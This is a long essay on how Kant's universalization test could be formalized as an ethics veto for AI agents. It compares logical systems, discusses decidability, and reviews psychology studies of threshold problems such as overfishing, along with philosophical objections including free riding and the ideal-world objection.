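An obligation to help someone in order to have leisure is poor advice, because helping usually takes up leisure. It can also produce a conflict. If we add the background fact that helping people does not cause Karli to have more free time, the maxim of helping someone in order to have leisure fails the test, because acting on it includes the help causing the leisure. The same maxim is then both obligatory and impermissible. Olson's definitions allow this because they determine whether a maxim is obligatory by testing a different maxim, the one with the opposite action.

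One could avoid the problem by dropping the purpose from the obligation and saying only that Karli must help somebody at some point. That would be closer to what Kant meant, since he didn't think people should help others for the sake of their own free time.

### A question for observation

In both logics, someone has to write down the background facts before a proof can begin, and a false premise about trust can make the result wrong. Kim and colleagues instead use logic to derive a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true for the action to be ethical, and then use observation to determine whether it is true.

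They call their version of Kant's formula the *generalization principle*. An action plan C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), in their format of reasons and action, is generalizable if and only if:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The formula means that a can rationally believe it is physically possible for everyone to have the same plan while a's reasons still apply and a acts on them.

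The watch thief's reasons are that he wants the item and that he can get away with stealing it. The test proposition is that he can rationally believe it possible for everyone with these reasons to steal while he still gets away with it. Kim and colleagues judge this false because shops would install security. They suggest checking by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. For the ambulance that uses its siren whenever this shortens the trip, one could similarly investigate whether other drivers would stop giving way.

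The thief's plan fails because "I can get away with it" is one of his reasons, and universal theft would make it false. If the reasons include what the agent relies on, the formula can detect the same kind of failure as the practical reading without a separate goal. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* gives an example of a lie that passes, in which the people who worked in the building where Anne Frank was hiding told the police that they didn't know where her family was. They lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with this reason lied, the police might stop believing such statements, but the lie would still not tell them where the family was. The verdict depends on how one states the reason, though. If the reason had been to make the police go away, the lie would stop working once the police expected it.

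A component that relies on observation doesn't need a premise as strong as B3, because it can use the finding that most shop owners would lock up their goods. But the formula as written doesn't fit this kind of evidence. If 95% of shop owners say they would lock up their watches, it is still physically possible for the thief to find a shop among the other 5%, and he can rationally believe that this is possible. Taken literally, the test proposition is then true, so stealing the watch passes. Kim and colleagues presumably mean what would *probably* happen, in which case somebody has to decide how probable success must be.

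In the ambulance example, Kim and colleagues apply the test by considering what would happen if all ambulances used their sirens on every trip. But the plan is to use the siren only when it shortens the trip. If drivers stopped giving way, the siren would no longer shorten any trips, and ambulances following the plan would leave it off. Drivers might then begin to give way again. Whether the plan passes depends on how drivers and ambulances behave once this process settles, which a survey of drivers' first reactions would not show.

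Kim and colleagues say that they borrow logical notation without defining a deductive system or a semantics (a precise account of what makes the formulas true). Their formula therefore specifies what to find out, but no theorem prover can derive a verdict from it the way Isabelle does from Singh's axiom. Generating test propositions from a list of if-then rules would be fairly simple. Evaluating them would be harder, and Kim and colleagues leave that to machine learning and other empirical methods.

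### McDonald's objections

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argued that the proposal requires too much of machines. To apply the generalization principle, an AI system has to judge what it is rational to believe and which conditions an agent regards as justifying an action. It also has to imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan, which goes well beyond recognizing patterns. McDonald thought these tasks might require major advances in AI, or might even be impossible.

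This objection was reasonable in 2022, but it is much weaker now. Current language models can easily describe how shops would respond to mass theft or how drivers would respond to constant sirens. Their predictions may be wrong, but that is a narrower concern than whether a machine can model such a world at all.

A second objection still holds. The formula can detect only contradictions in conception, because it checks whether the agent's reasons could still apply in the universalized world. For example, everyone could plan to ignore people in need because helping them would be inconvenient, and helping would still be inconvenient. The plan therefore passes, although Kant thought nobody could rationally will a world in which everyone followed it.

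Kim and colleagues partly answer this by presenting generalization as only one necessary condition for ethical action and adding two further principles, about utility and autonomy. One could also extend the formula itself to require that it be possible for everyone to have the plan while a still has whatever every agent must want. Olson's proof about helping works in roughly this way, with being alive as the required end. But somebody would have to supply the list of required ends, which can't be derived from observation alone.

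McDonald also describes a case called Veer. In a future where everyone travels in self-driving cars, all buyers agree that in an unavoidable crash, a car may save its passengers by steering into a pedestrian, or into a group of pedestrians smaller than the number of people in the car. This policy is generalizable because it still saves passengers when everyone adopts it. McDonald considers it wrong anyway, because it uses innocent bystanders merely as a means to save others. The policy would also pass on Korsgaard's practical reading, as would the surgeon's plan to kill one person for organs, so the objection applies to much more than this one formula. McDonald recommends giving more weight to Kant's formula against treating people merely as means, but doubts that a machine could reliably recognize what counts as a person or as "merely" using one.

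Finally, McDonald discusses Powers's point that Kant's arguments rely on supplementary principles that allow exceptions, and that strict logic handles such principles badly. The division of work proposed by Kim and colleagues could avoid this problem, because the principles never have to appear in the logic. An observer can conclude that lenders would stop lending on trust without claiming that every lender would.

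### When the search finds nothing

A proof is a finite list of steps that a program can check, so a program can search for a contradiction by generating all possible proofs in order of length. It will eventually find a contradiction if one follows from the premises, but it may search forever if none does. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every set of premises in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether a contradiction follows. The same limit applies to Olson's logic, which contains first-order logic, and to the more powerful logic that Singh's system uses.

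A program can sometimes prove that premises are consistent by finding a small world in which they are all true. Nitpick did this for Singh's axiom with a model of one possible world and two people, which showed that the enlarged logic is consistent. But this method doesn't always work, because some consistent premises are true only in infinite worlds. Suppose that there is at least one lender, that every lender has borrowed from a richer lender, that if A is richer than B and B is richer than C then A is richer than C, and that nobody is richer than himself. These premises are consistent, but they can't all be true of a finite group, because its richest lender would have nobody to borrow from. A program could therefore search forever without finding either a finite world or a contradiction.

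A decision to block an action can therefore rest on a proof that anyone can check, but a decision to allow one often can't. The systems differ in what they return when a search finds nothing.

Singh's axiom prohibits maxims that are not universalizable, but doesn't imply that universalizable ones are permissible. If Isabelle finds no proof of a prohibition, the user can look for a proof that the maxim is permissible, or use Nitpick to show that the prohibition doesn't follow from the facts supplied. If none of these attempts succeeds, the system gives no verdict.

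Olson has two rules. Under the main rule, a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows. Under the second, a default, a maxim is impermissible if one can't prove it permissible. The rules agree for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly what follows from the premises, but they can disagree for a program with an hour to run. If the program finds no contradiction but can't show that there is none, the default makes the maxim impermissible, even if none exists.

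The result can be the reverse of what a designer would want. With almost no background facts, the program can quickly establish that nothing contradictory follows from Karli's false promise, which is then classified as permissible. If the program has thousands of facts about banking, it may run out of time while checking an honest promise, which is then classified as impermissible. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes an older system, built on the prover Athena, that avoided relying on such a default. If an agent's automated reasoning fails, the agent is supposed to suspend its operation and ask a person.

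Another approach is to use models small enough to check completely. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) represent a situation as a finite list of true-or-false statements, with equations for how they affect each other. For example, the light goes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb isn't broken. They don't allow circular dependence, so the program can work out each consequence in turn and always reaches a verdict. They apply this method to Kant's formula about treating people as means, rather than to universalization.

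Diekmann offers a finite check that is closer to the universalization test. In his model, a maxim is a rule that determines whether an outcome is acceptable to a given person. The program takes every pair of people, lets one of them act, and lists every case in which the other finds the result unacceptable. In one example there are four people, the action is to set one's own wealth to 3, and the maxim is that nobody wants to lose anything. If everyone starts with 0, the list is empty and the action passes. If Bob starts with 4, the list has one case, with Bob as both actor and victim, and it shows everyone's wealth before and after. This is a much more useful explanation than an unfinished search provides.

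But Diekmann's program models people acting one at a time in the world as it is, not everyone acting together, so it leaves out effects such as people losing trust or shops locking up their watches. He presents the model as a personal interpretation that partly contradicts Kant, since it judges actions by their outcomes. His later test of maxims themselves is defined over every possible action, so he has to restrict it to a finite set to make it run.

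| System | How it reaches a verdict | If it finds no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Searches for a proof in Isabelle | No verdict, unless another proof shows that the maxim is permissible |
| Olson | Derives a contradiction from the maxim and its universal law | Permissible if none exists; impermissible by default if permissibility remains unproved |
| Kim and colleagues | Derives a test proposition and checks it by observation | The plan passes this test if the proposition is true; unsettled if the evidence is missing |
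| Diekmann | Checks every pair of people in a finite population | An empty list of objections, so the action passes |

A finite model of the loan story could include everyone acting together. It might have 50 borrowers and ten lenders, with the lenders stopping once the share of false promises passes a threshold. The program could simulate all 50 borrowers lying and report whether any of them still got a loan, and it would always finish. But somebody would have to find out what the threshold is for real lenders, and if that number were wrong, the program could return the wrong verdict without any sign of a problem.

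## Threshold problems, where the test is best defined

If lenders stop lending only once too many promises are false, a single lie may make no difference. Many shared resources work the same way. Levine and colleagues use the term *threshold problem* for cases where an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. The question "what if everyone felt free to do that?" has its clearest meaning in these cases, and psychologists have used them to test whether people reason by asking it.

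### Three ways that harm can add up

Suppose 20 people fish in a lake and earn 10 each. A new hook raises its user's earnings to 12, but if more than seven people use it, the fish population collapses and everyone earns 2. Let U(n) be the total welfare of everyone affected when n people act. Here U(n) is 200 + 2n for up to seven users and 40 for eight or more.

In a threshold problem, U(n) drops only over a limited range of n. Levine and colleagues contrast this with *aggregation problems*, such as littering, in which each additional act lowers the total by about the same amount. In *coordination problems*, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the total is highest when everyone does the same thing. The table uses made-up numbers for a population of 20.

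| Shape of U(n) | Act | Nobody acts | One person acts | All 20 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Using the new hook | 200 | 202 | 40 |
| Aggregation | Dropping litter | 200 | 199 | 180 |
| Coordination | Driving on the left where others drive on the right | 200 | 150 | 200 |

A component that checked only for actual harm would compare U(0) with U(1). It would block the litterer and the driver without having to calculate what would happen if others did the same. But it would allow the hook, because one user gains 2 and nobody loses. The threshold problem is the only case where universalizing produces a veto that the simpler check would miss.

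One could reply that the simpler check should allow for uncertainty. A fisher who doesn't know how many others will use the hook might be the eighth user, who lowers the total from 214 to 40. Suppose that otherwise he is one of the first seven and adds 2. Using the hook then lowers the expected total if his chance of being the eighth is greater than 1 in 88. An ordinary forecast of consequences would therefore often block the hook too.

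Philosophers disagree about how much this reply achieves. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues against it, and *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* argues that some single acts make no difference, even setting aside acts with tiny effects. At the lake, the reply fails when the fisher knows what the others will do. If he knows that nobody else will use the hook, he can't be the eighth user. If he knows that a dozen people already use it, the fish are doomed whatever he does. The universalization test can still block him in both cases, because it depends on how many people *want* to use the hook.

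### The interested-parties model

Levine and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for the probability that a person will judge an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

- nᵢ is the number of interested parties, meaning those who would do the act if they felt morally free to.
- U(0) is total welfare if everyone feels bound not to act, so nobody does.
- U(nᵢ) is total welfare if everyone feels free to act, so all the interested parties do.
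- τ sets how strongly the difference between these two totals affects the judgment.
- β is a general bias. A positive β makes people more inclined to call the act unacceptable when the totals are about equal.
- e is the constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms. The whole expression is a *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If three people want the hook, including the fisher who is deciding, U(3) is 206, compared with 200 if nobody uses it. With τ at 0.05 and β at 0, the exponent is 0.05 × (200 − 206) = −0.3, and the probability of "acceptable" is about 57%. If 19 people want the hook, U(19) is 40, the exponent is 8 and the probability is about 0.03%. A larger τ makes people more sensitive to small differences, so raising it to 0.5 increases the probability in the three-person case from 57% to 95%. With τ at 0.05 and β at 1, the probability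 in that case is 33%, although the hook still does no harm.

A veto component doesn't need to predict how people vary, so it can drop τ and β and block the act if U(nᵢ) is less than U(0). It would allow the hook with three interested parties and block it with 19, even though a single user harms nobody. It has to count carefully near the threshold, because if seven people besides the fisher want the hook, the count is eight and the total is 40 instead of 214.

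The count must also leave out people who don't want to use the hook. If only three of the 20 fishers wanted to use it but the component counted all 20, it would block a harmless act, which is the same mistake as forbidding people to become dentists.

Levine and colleagues compared their model with several others. An outcome model bases its predictions on what one more user would change, given how many people are actually using the hook. A pessimistic version assumes that everyone who wants to use the hook will. With 12 other interested people, this version predicts that people will find using the hook acceptable, because one more user can't make things worse. A norm model bases its predictions on how many people think the act is wrong, without considering what would happen to the fish.

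### What people said about the fishing hook

In a preliminary study, participants read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and said which of four explanations were convincing. For threshold problems such as overfishing, they accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses. They accepted an explanation based on harm to someone in only 20%, and one based on unfairness in 32%. For harms such as hitting a person, they accepted the harm explanation in 90% of responses, though they also accepted the one about everyone doing it in about half.

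People's explanations may not match how they judge, so the next experiments varied the facts. In study 2a, John, one of 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake, wants to use a powerful new hook. The hook would do no damage if fewer than three people used it, but would certainly wipe out the fish by the end of the summer if more than seven did. John asks each of the others about it. In one version, nobody else is interested, because they have enough fish and enjoy a leisurely pace. In the other, all 19 would like to use the hook but have decided against it to protect the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only user.

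The study analysed answers from 608 people. Of those who read that nobody else was interested, 76% said John could use the hook, compared with 44% of those who read that everyone was interested. The actual consequences were the same in both versions, so an ordinary outcome model can't explain the difference. Stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams produced similar results.

But because the 19 people held back, there might have seemed to be a rule against the hook. John could also look like a free rider who profits from other people's restraint. When a separate group considered why his act was wrong, 56% accepted that it was unfair, although 86% accepted the explanation about everyone doing it.

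Study 2b dealt with much of this problem. All the holidaymakers would be interested in the hook if they felt free to use it, but everyone except John is committed to traditional fishing and knows nothing about any danger to the fish. The two versions differ only in whether the fish population would be destroyed if more than five people used the hook. Among 250 people, 93% approved of John's using the hook when there was no threshold, and 51% approved when there was. If participants had simply inferred a rule from the others' restraint, they should have disapproved equally in both versions.

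The researchers excluded 394 of 1,000 recruits from study 2a and 181 of 431 from study 2b for failing control questions. This was reasonable, because someone who doubted that John would be the only user might have been worrying about actual harm. But the percentages may not hold for people who read such cases less carefully.

In study 4, each participant judged the hook six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. For some participants, the damage began above four users and the fish died out at seven, while for others the range was 10 to 13. On average, approval fell fastest where the number of interested people crossed the threshold, so participants were not simply reacting to larger numbers.

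The average hides a large disagreement, however. About 55% of participants found John's act acceptable every time, and 18% found it unacceptable every time. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly in the way the model predicts. Levine and colleagues fitted their formula to this last group alone, so its close fit describes a minority of participants. A component that used the formula would block acts that more than half of participants always found acceptable.

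Study 5 tested children aged 4 to 11. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that children use to walk home. In one version, he is the only child who wants a rock, and in the other, all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. Children were more likely to allow it when only Jimmy wanted a rock, with no clear change with age. This counts against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that such reasoning normally requires philosophical training.

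MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* reported that most children thought taking a rock was wrong if everyone wanted one and fine if only one child did. This is misleading about individual children, since 143 of the 180 who judged two stories gave the same answer to both. Another 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. The evidence for universalization in children is therefore much weaker than in adults, and Levine and colleagues advise caution about it.

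### The tour boat and whose welfare counts

John uses the hook to catch more fish, so universal use would harm him along with everyone else. Study 3 separated his interests from those of the other people on the lake by having him run a motorized tour boat instead. A new engine oil would increase his profits and could increase the fishers' profits too, but if too many people used it, the fish would die. John doesn't depend on the fish, so his plan would work even if everyone used the oil.

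People still took the fishers into account. 71% said John could use the oil when few were interested in it, compared with 42% when many were. A separate group understood the story as intended, with 90% saying that universal use would leave John at least as likely to achieve his goal, but only 14% saying that it would leave people no worse off overall.

Under the practical reading, which Singh and Olson formalized, a maxim fails if it would defeat its own goal when everyone acted on it. John's maxim is to use the new oil to increase his profits from tours, and it would still achieve that goal if everyone acted on it. A veto that checked for a practical contradiction would therefore let him proceed. A veto that followed most participants' judgments would block him when interest was high, but it would be comparing welfare instead of detecting incoherence.

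If the component does compare welfare, adding up gains and losses can hide who loses. Suppose 19 fishers would each lose 8 if everyone used the oil, or 152 in total. If John's extra profit were 160, the total would rise and the component would let him ruin all 19 fishers. Levine and colleagues don't claim that people simply do this sum. Participants might instead have been imagining what everyone on the lake could agree to, in which case John would probably have to compensate the fishers. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

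### Later studies of human judgment

The stories about the hook stated how many users it would take to destroy the fish. Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested whether people could work out for themselves what would happen if everyone did the same thing. Participants watched videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue to get it faster. The 39 maps had different obstacles and water sources. On some, everyone could leave the queue without trouble, while on others they would all get stuck in a narrow passage.

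The researchers simulated each character heading straight for the water, treating the others as obstacles and choosing a new path at every step. The results had a correlation of 0.84 with people's own estimates of what would happen if everyone felt free to leave the queue. A model based on four measures of the lone queue-jumper's actual effects also had a correlation of 0.84 with the moral judgments of a separate group, and adding the simulated universal outcome raised it to 0.89. On one map, people judged queue-jumping wrong even though the lone queue-jumper improved overall welfare and caused only slight harm. Universal queue-jumping there would have slowed everyone down.

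About 64% of participants appeared to use universalization, far more than the 27% in the hook study, though the two studies measured it differently. Total welfare was the best measure of the universalized outcome, but the amount of harm to those who lost time did nearly as well. Kwon and colleagues also found that the effects people had just seen one queue-jumper cause influenced their estimates of what would happen if everyone did the same. A veto component could make the same mistake if it predicted the result of its own action before predicting the result of everyone acting that way.

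It is unclear how people manage such a complicated simulation. *How do People Universalize?* compares models that use quick rules of thumb with models that search more thoroughly through what each person might do.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied more familiar queues. They gave 301 people a selection from 25 stories set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. In one, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon and wants to ask the cashier for another without queuing. Participants estimated how the act would affect various people and how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same. This last estimate correlated most strongly with whether they found the act acceptable. However, the same people made the estimates and judged the acts, so some may have predicted a bad outcome because they already disapproved.

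Economists have developed a different formula, which *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) applies to shoppers. A consumer with "degree of morality" κ imagines that each other person copies her choice with probability κ, then chooses whatever maximizes her own expected payoff. She imagines no one copying her if κ is 0 and everyone copying her if κ is 1.

At the lake, a fisher with κ = 0.1 would use the hook, because the chance that at least seven of the other 19 would copy her is only about 0.2%. At κ = 0.5 that chance is about 92%, and her expected earnings would fall from 10 to 2.8, so she would keep her old hook. This approach doesn't require counting the interested parties, but somebody has to choose κ. It is also based only on the chooser's own payoff, so it would allow the tour-boat operator to use the oil at any κ.

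People may combine universalization reasoning with concern for others. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) describes a 2024 study by van Leeuwen and Alger in which a model with both elements explained behaviour better than a model with only one.

The psychological evidence is limited. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews research on moral reasoning based on what people could agree to. Its evidence for universalization comes from the experiments by Levine and colleagues and the study of queues by Awad and colleagues. Le Pargneux says investigations in this area are "still in their infancy".

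Even much better evidence about how people judge would not show how they ought to judge. Awad and colleagues explicitly say that their work describes what people think is right or wrong. The 55% who always let John use the hook might be correct, since he knows that nobody else will use it and that he will harm no one. They might also be wrong, since John allows himself something he could not allow everyone who wants it, and his catch is safe only because the others don't do the same.

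John's defence would be less convincing coming from an AI agent. If the same software advised all 20 fishers, each copy might reason that one more hook does no harm, and the lake would collapse. The agent could use John's argument only if it had good evidence that the other copies would decide differently.

### What the test needs to know

The hook experiments have clear answers because each story specifies the population, the number of interested people and how the fish respond. An agent outside such a story would have to find these out, and a mistake about any of them can reverse the verdict.

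**A known population.** The component needs information about who could act on the maxim and whose welfare counts. Suppose six residents and five weekend visitors want the hook. A component that counts only residents would predict no damage and allow the hook, but 11 users would kill the fish. The wording of the maxim also affects the count. Levine and colleagues ask how people decide whether John's rule gives permission to everyone, only to people named John, or only on the date when he acts. The rule for people named John would probably pass, through the same kind of narrow wording that let John Doe lie for money. The experiments largely avoid this problem by telling participants who is interested in using the hook.

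**Known interest.** The component also needs the number of people who would act if they felt free to. Their present behaviour doesn't reveal this, because someone who refrains on principle looks the same as someone who doesn't care. John could ask the 19 others, but an agent will usually have to estimate. If it assigns a 90% chance to six people wanting the hook and a 10% chance to eight, the expected total is 0.9 × 212 + 0.1 × 40 = 194.8. Because this is below 200, the agent would block the hook even though its best guess is that the hook is harmless. With these totals, any chance above about 7% that eight people want the hook is enough for a veto.

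The test needs a **known response curve**, U(n), which gives total welfare for each number of people acting. If nine people want the hook and the lake can support only seven users, the total is 40 and the component blocks the hook. If the lake can support ten, the total is 218 and the hook passes. Researchers can supply the limit in an experiment, as *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) does in a fishery simulation with AI agents, but for a real lake the limit is an uncertain estimate. The curve also depends on the period it covers, because the losses might appear only late in the summer.

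When a threshold is well known, a law or quota often already settles the matter. Sydney Levine, who led the 2020 study, told MIT News that governments have solved many such problems by regulation, for example by making it illegal to ride a bus without paying. Universalization is more useful when a situation is new and no rule exists, but that is also when people know least about the response curve. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, someone deciding whether to wear a mask could ask what would happen if nobody wore one, but would have had trouble estimating how many unmasked people would cause an outbreak.

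## Cases with no verdict or the wrong one

Given the number of people at the lake who wanted the hook and how the fish would respond, a component could reach a sensible verdict. In other cases the test fails even with all the facts, an honest description of the maxim and a proof search that finishes. These failures come from assuming that everyone acts alike, and some are easier to fix than others.

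### When acting and not acting both fail

In *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), the American philosopher Marcus Singer turned the question "what if everyone did that?" into an argument. *The Generalization Argument Defended* (Lucey, 2015) sets out its two premises. The first is that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do x, then not everyone ought to do x. The second is that if not everyone ought to do x, then nobody ought to do x without an adequate justification. It follows that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do x, each person needs an adequate justification for doing it.

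Singer noticed that asking what would happen if everyone did the same seems to forbid both growing food and not growing it. Everyone would starve if nobody grew food, and nobody would make clothes, build houses or treat the sick if everyone only grew food. Singer was considering whether the results would be disastrous, but Kant's test has the same difficulty. "Grow food in order to earn a living" fails because farmers would have no customers if everybody farmed. "Leave farming to others, in order to have time for other work" fails because everyone would starve. A component that tested both maxims would block both, even though everyone has to do one or the other.

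Singer called an argument *invertible* if disaster would follow both from everyone doing x and from nobody doing it, and held that an invertible argument proves nothing. In some arguments, an arbitrary detail obscures this problem. For example, one could argue that nobody may eat dinner at six because, if everyone did, nobody would be running the hospitals. The same argument works for every other hour, so together these arguments would forbid eating. Singer called such arguments *reiterable* and rejected them too.

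Lucey lists two further restrictions. The argument can apply to a limited group, such as doctors, and it allows exceptions for reasons that aren't reiterable. "My one false promise will do no harm" is reiterable, because every liar could say it, so it doesn't justify an exception. According to Lucey, the philosopher David Keyt overlooks these restrictions in each of his three counterexamples to Singer's argument.

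To apply Singer's rule, the component must test both acting and not acting, and return no verdict if both fail. This removes the false vetoes on farmers, but the result depends on how the action is described. "Take antibiotics" is invertible because it fails both tests: universal use would breed resistant bacteria, and universal refusal would let people die of infections. "Take antibiotics for a cold" fails only the first, since antibiotics don't cure colds and nobody would suffer if everyone with a cold refused them. A component that tested only the broader description would miss the justified veto on taking antibiotics for a cold.

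Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, offers a way to get a verdict where Singer's rule gives none. The paper uses Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's example of Dalrymple, a farmer who gives up farming to become a dentist. Salomon describes what Dalrymple does as pursuing her dreams, and imagines everyone in her community doing the same. If most of her neighbours love farming, there is still plenty of food and she may go. But if most of them hate it, the result is a famine, and they could fairly ask why she is the one who gets to leave.

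Salomon has a reason for choosing this description besides getting the right answer. The question is supposed to reveal people who put their own wishes above everyone else's, so one should test an action under a description that would appeal to most people. Farmers who love farming want to pursue their own dreams, even though they don't want to be dentists.

The proposal works less well where everyone hates farming but the community could spare some farmers. Suppose a village has 100 farmers and needs only 60. If all 100 left, the village would starve, so the test rules out each farmer's leaving, even though 40 could go without harming anyone. The test also provides no way to choose which 40. The villagers could adopt a different maxim, "leave if I win one of 40 places in a lottery", which everyone can follow.

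### When both choices pass

The maxims of driving on the left and driving on the right both pass the test, so it doesn't determine which side to drive on. Forschler reports that Russell Hardin used driving as an objection to one interpretation of Singer's argument. On that interpretation, it would be right to drive on the left now because it would be desirable for everyone to do so, a result Hardin called "absurd – murderous and suicidal".

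A component that tests only the proposed action would pass left-hand driving in France, which it should veto. If it also tested the alternative, both rules would pass despite being incompatible, and it could not determine which to follow. A less dangerous example is a booking agent that writes 3 April as 03/04. This rule would cause no confusion if everyone used it, but an American hotel will expect the guest on 4 March.

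The natural fix is the maxim "drive on whichever side other people use". It passes the test and gives the right instruction in every country, but the test doesn't require it. The test rejects one opposite, "drive on the side that most people don't use", because people can't all do the opposite of what most of them do. But it permits another, "drive on the side that the road signs forbid", since everyone would then be on the same side and arrive safely. So the component needs a separate check of what happens to someone who breaks the existing convention.

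*The true function of the generalization argument* makes the much broader claim that "what if everyone did x?" is effective only when an institution contrary to the imagined one already exists, and that people use it only against those who break current institutional rules. On this view, the moral force comes from the existing institution rather than from universalizing. This fits driving well but the fishing hook less well, because many participants objected to the hook even when others held back for reasons unrelated to protecting the fish.

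### Rules that work because other people differ

Barbara Herman discussed a person who plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the neighbours are at church and the courts are free. If everyone did the same, the courts would be full, so the maxim fails. Nothing is wrong with playing tennis while others are at church, so this is a false veto. The test produces a similar false veto for the collector who never sells his clockwork trains.

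The usual reply is that these people have left a condition out of their maxims. The tennis player would not insist on playing if the courts were full, so the maxim should be "play on Sunday at ten if a court is free". If 200 residents adopt this maxim and there are four courts, 16 people can play doubles. The other 184 find no free court and do something else, and all 200 have followed the maxim.

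The collector has to choose a condition more carefully. "Buy trains when somebody is selling, and never sell them" still fails the test, because if everyone followed it, nobody would sell. "Keep a train as long as I value it more than its price" passes, because people who care less about trains would still sell them.

Forschler agrees with Korsgaard that the test prompts people to add such sensible qualifications. The worry is that wrongdoers can add them too. In *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*, McCarty argues that conditional clauses can correct false vetoes without creating missed vetoes elsewhere. Herman doubted this, because a free rider seems able to use the same clause as the tennis player.

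The clause helps a wrongdoer with some wrongs but not others. If everyone follows the maxim "when short of money, and when lenders still trust people like me, promise falsely to repay a loan", and everyone knows this, lenders realize that people short of money will lie as soon as they are trusted. Lenders therefore don't trust them, so the condition is never met and the maxim never gets anyone a loan. A component can block this maxim by requiring that a maxim achieve its goal at least sometimes in the universalized world.

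The maxim "when the street is clean, drop my litter, to save carrying it home" passes for the same reason as the tennis player's, but the litterer is a free rider. The plan doesn't depend on deceiving anyone, so it still works when everyone knows the rule. Each morning, the first people to arrive after the sweepers drop their litter. Later arrivals find a dirty street and carry theirs home. Everyone has followed the rule, and everyone who dropped litter avoided carrying it. Forschler says that telling the litterer's kind of maxim from the tennis player's stumped both Herman and the Kant scholar Allen Wood.

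Forschler proposes comparing how the two acts affect other people. People in general become more likely to get what they want as more people take unused courts, and less likely as more people litter. This comparison distinguishes the cases correctly, but it relies on outcomes.

Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, looks for the difference between innocent cases and free riding in the maxim. The innocent tennis players care whether others would prefer to play now or later, and act accordingly. Free riders act regardless of what others prefer. The litterer, for example, drops his rubbish even though his neighbours would also like to avoid carrying theirs home.

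Salomon thinks fairness depends on the neighbours' actual preferences, whatever the agent's attitude to them. Suppose Dalrymple would leave farming regardless of what her neighbours wanted, and by luck they all love farming. On Wieland's account she acts unfairly, while Salomon sees at most a flaw in her character. The disagreement would affect a software agent that books a court every Sunday at ten without checking whether anyone else wants it. A component based on Wieland's account would block the booking even if nobody else wanted the court. One based on Salomon's would allow it in that case, but would first have to find out what other people wanted.

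Salomon imagines a community in which everyone drives to work in cars that burn a lot of fuel and nobody has begun to cut emissions. If everyone drives such a car, the climate suffers, so the test rules out driving one. But Salomon argues that a driver there isn't making an exception of herself, because she isn't relying on anyone else's restraint. One could therefore apply the test only where other people are already doing their part. This would be a dangerous restriction for a veto, since the test would then not apply in the communities with the most serious problems.

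Millgram argues that adding conditions to a maxim can't fully replace making exceptions to it, and that the test therefore fails when applied to itself. If everyone followed the policy of acting only on maxims that pass the test, they would refuse every request for an exception to their own rules, because a universal law has no exceptions. But people need such exceptions for the same reason they need help, as Millgram needed a few minutes in the permit-only car park in Milan. The policy would frustrate something that every agent must want, so it fails the test. Kantians can reply that the attendant should have had a better rule, one that allows short stops. But this is the same repair as in the tennis player's case, and it again leads to rules as complicated as the tax code.

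### Rules that are safe only if everyone follows them

An agent whose maxim is wrongly blocked has a reason to look for a better version, but nothing prompts the agent to add a missing condition when the test wrongly passes a maxim. Forschler considers these missed vetoes the more serious weakness. He distinguishes two kinds, one of which involves harms that disappear when everyone acts on the maxim.

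Suppose an AI agent negotiates purchases for a company and follows the maxim "state my client's limit at the start, to reach a fair price quickly". The company will pay up to £120 for a part, and the seller will accept £80. If both sides state their limits, they can agree on £100 in a minute, so the maxim passes the test. But if the agent states its client's limit and the seller doesn't state his, the seller knows he can ask for £119.

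Disarmament has the same structure with far more at stake. If all ten states in a region gave up their weapons, none could attack another, but if only nine did, the tenth could conquer them. "Disarm, in order to live in peace" still passes, because the test applies only to the world where all ten disarm.

Philosophers call this the *ideal world objection*. It also applies to *rule consequentialism*, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if generally adopted. Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, counts Kant's law-of-nature formula among the objection's targets.

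Adding a condition, such as "disarm, but keep enough weapons for defence while anyone else is armed", does not solve the problem. This rule passes the test, but so do the original and a much worse rule, "disarm, but attack while anyone else is armed". If all ten states follow any one of these rules, nobody is armed, so the conditions never apply. Derek Parfit made this point about pacifism, where an equally successful rule is to avoid violence unless someone else is violent first, and then to kill as many people as possible.

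The table gives made-up figures for total welfare in the region.

| Rule | All ten states follow it | Nine follow it | Five follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Disarm, but keep defences while others are armed | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Disarm, but attack while others are armed | 100 | −500 | −900 |

The universalization test uses only the column where all ten states comply, and there the rules tie. Rule consequentialists have tried using other columns, and Podgorski, in *Wouldn’t it be Nice?*, surveys their proposals:

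- Brad Hooker assumes that 90% of people accept the rule. Here that favours keeping defences, by 80 to 10 and −500.
- Michael Ridge averages over different levels of compliance. For these three levels the averages are about 37, 80 and −433, so keeping defences wins again.
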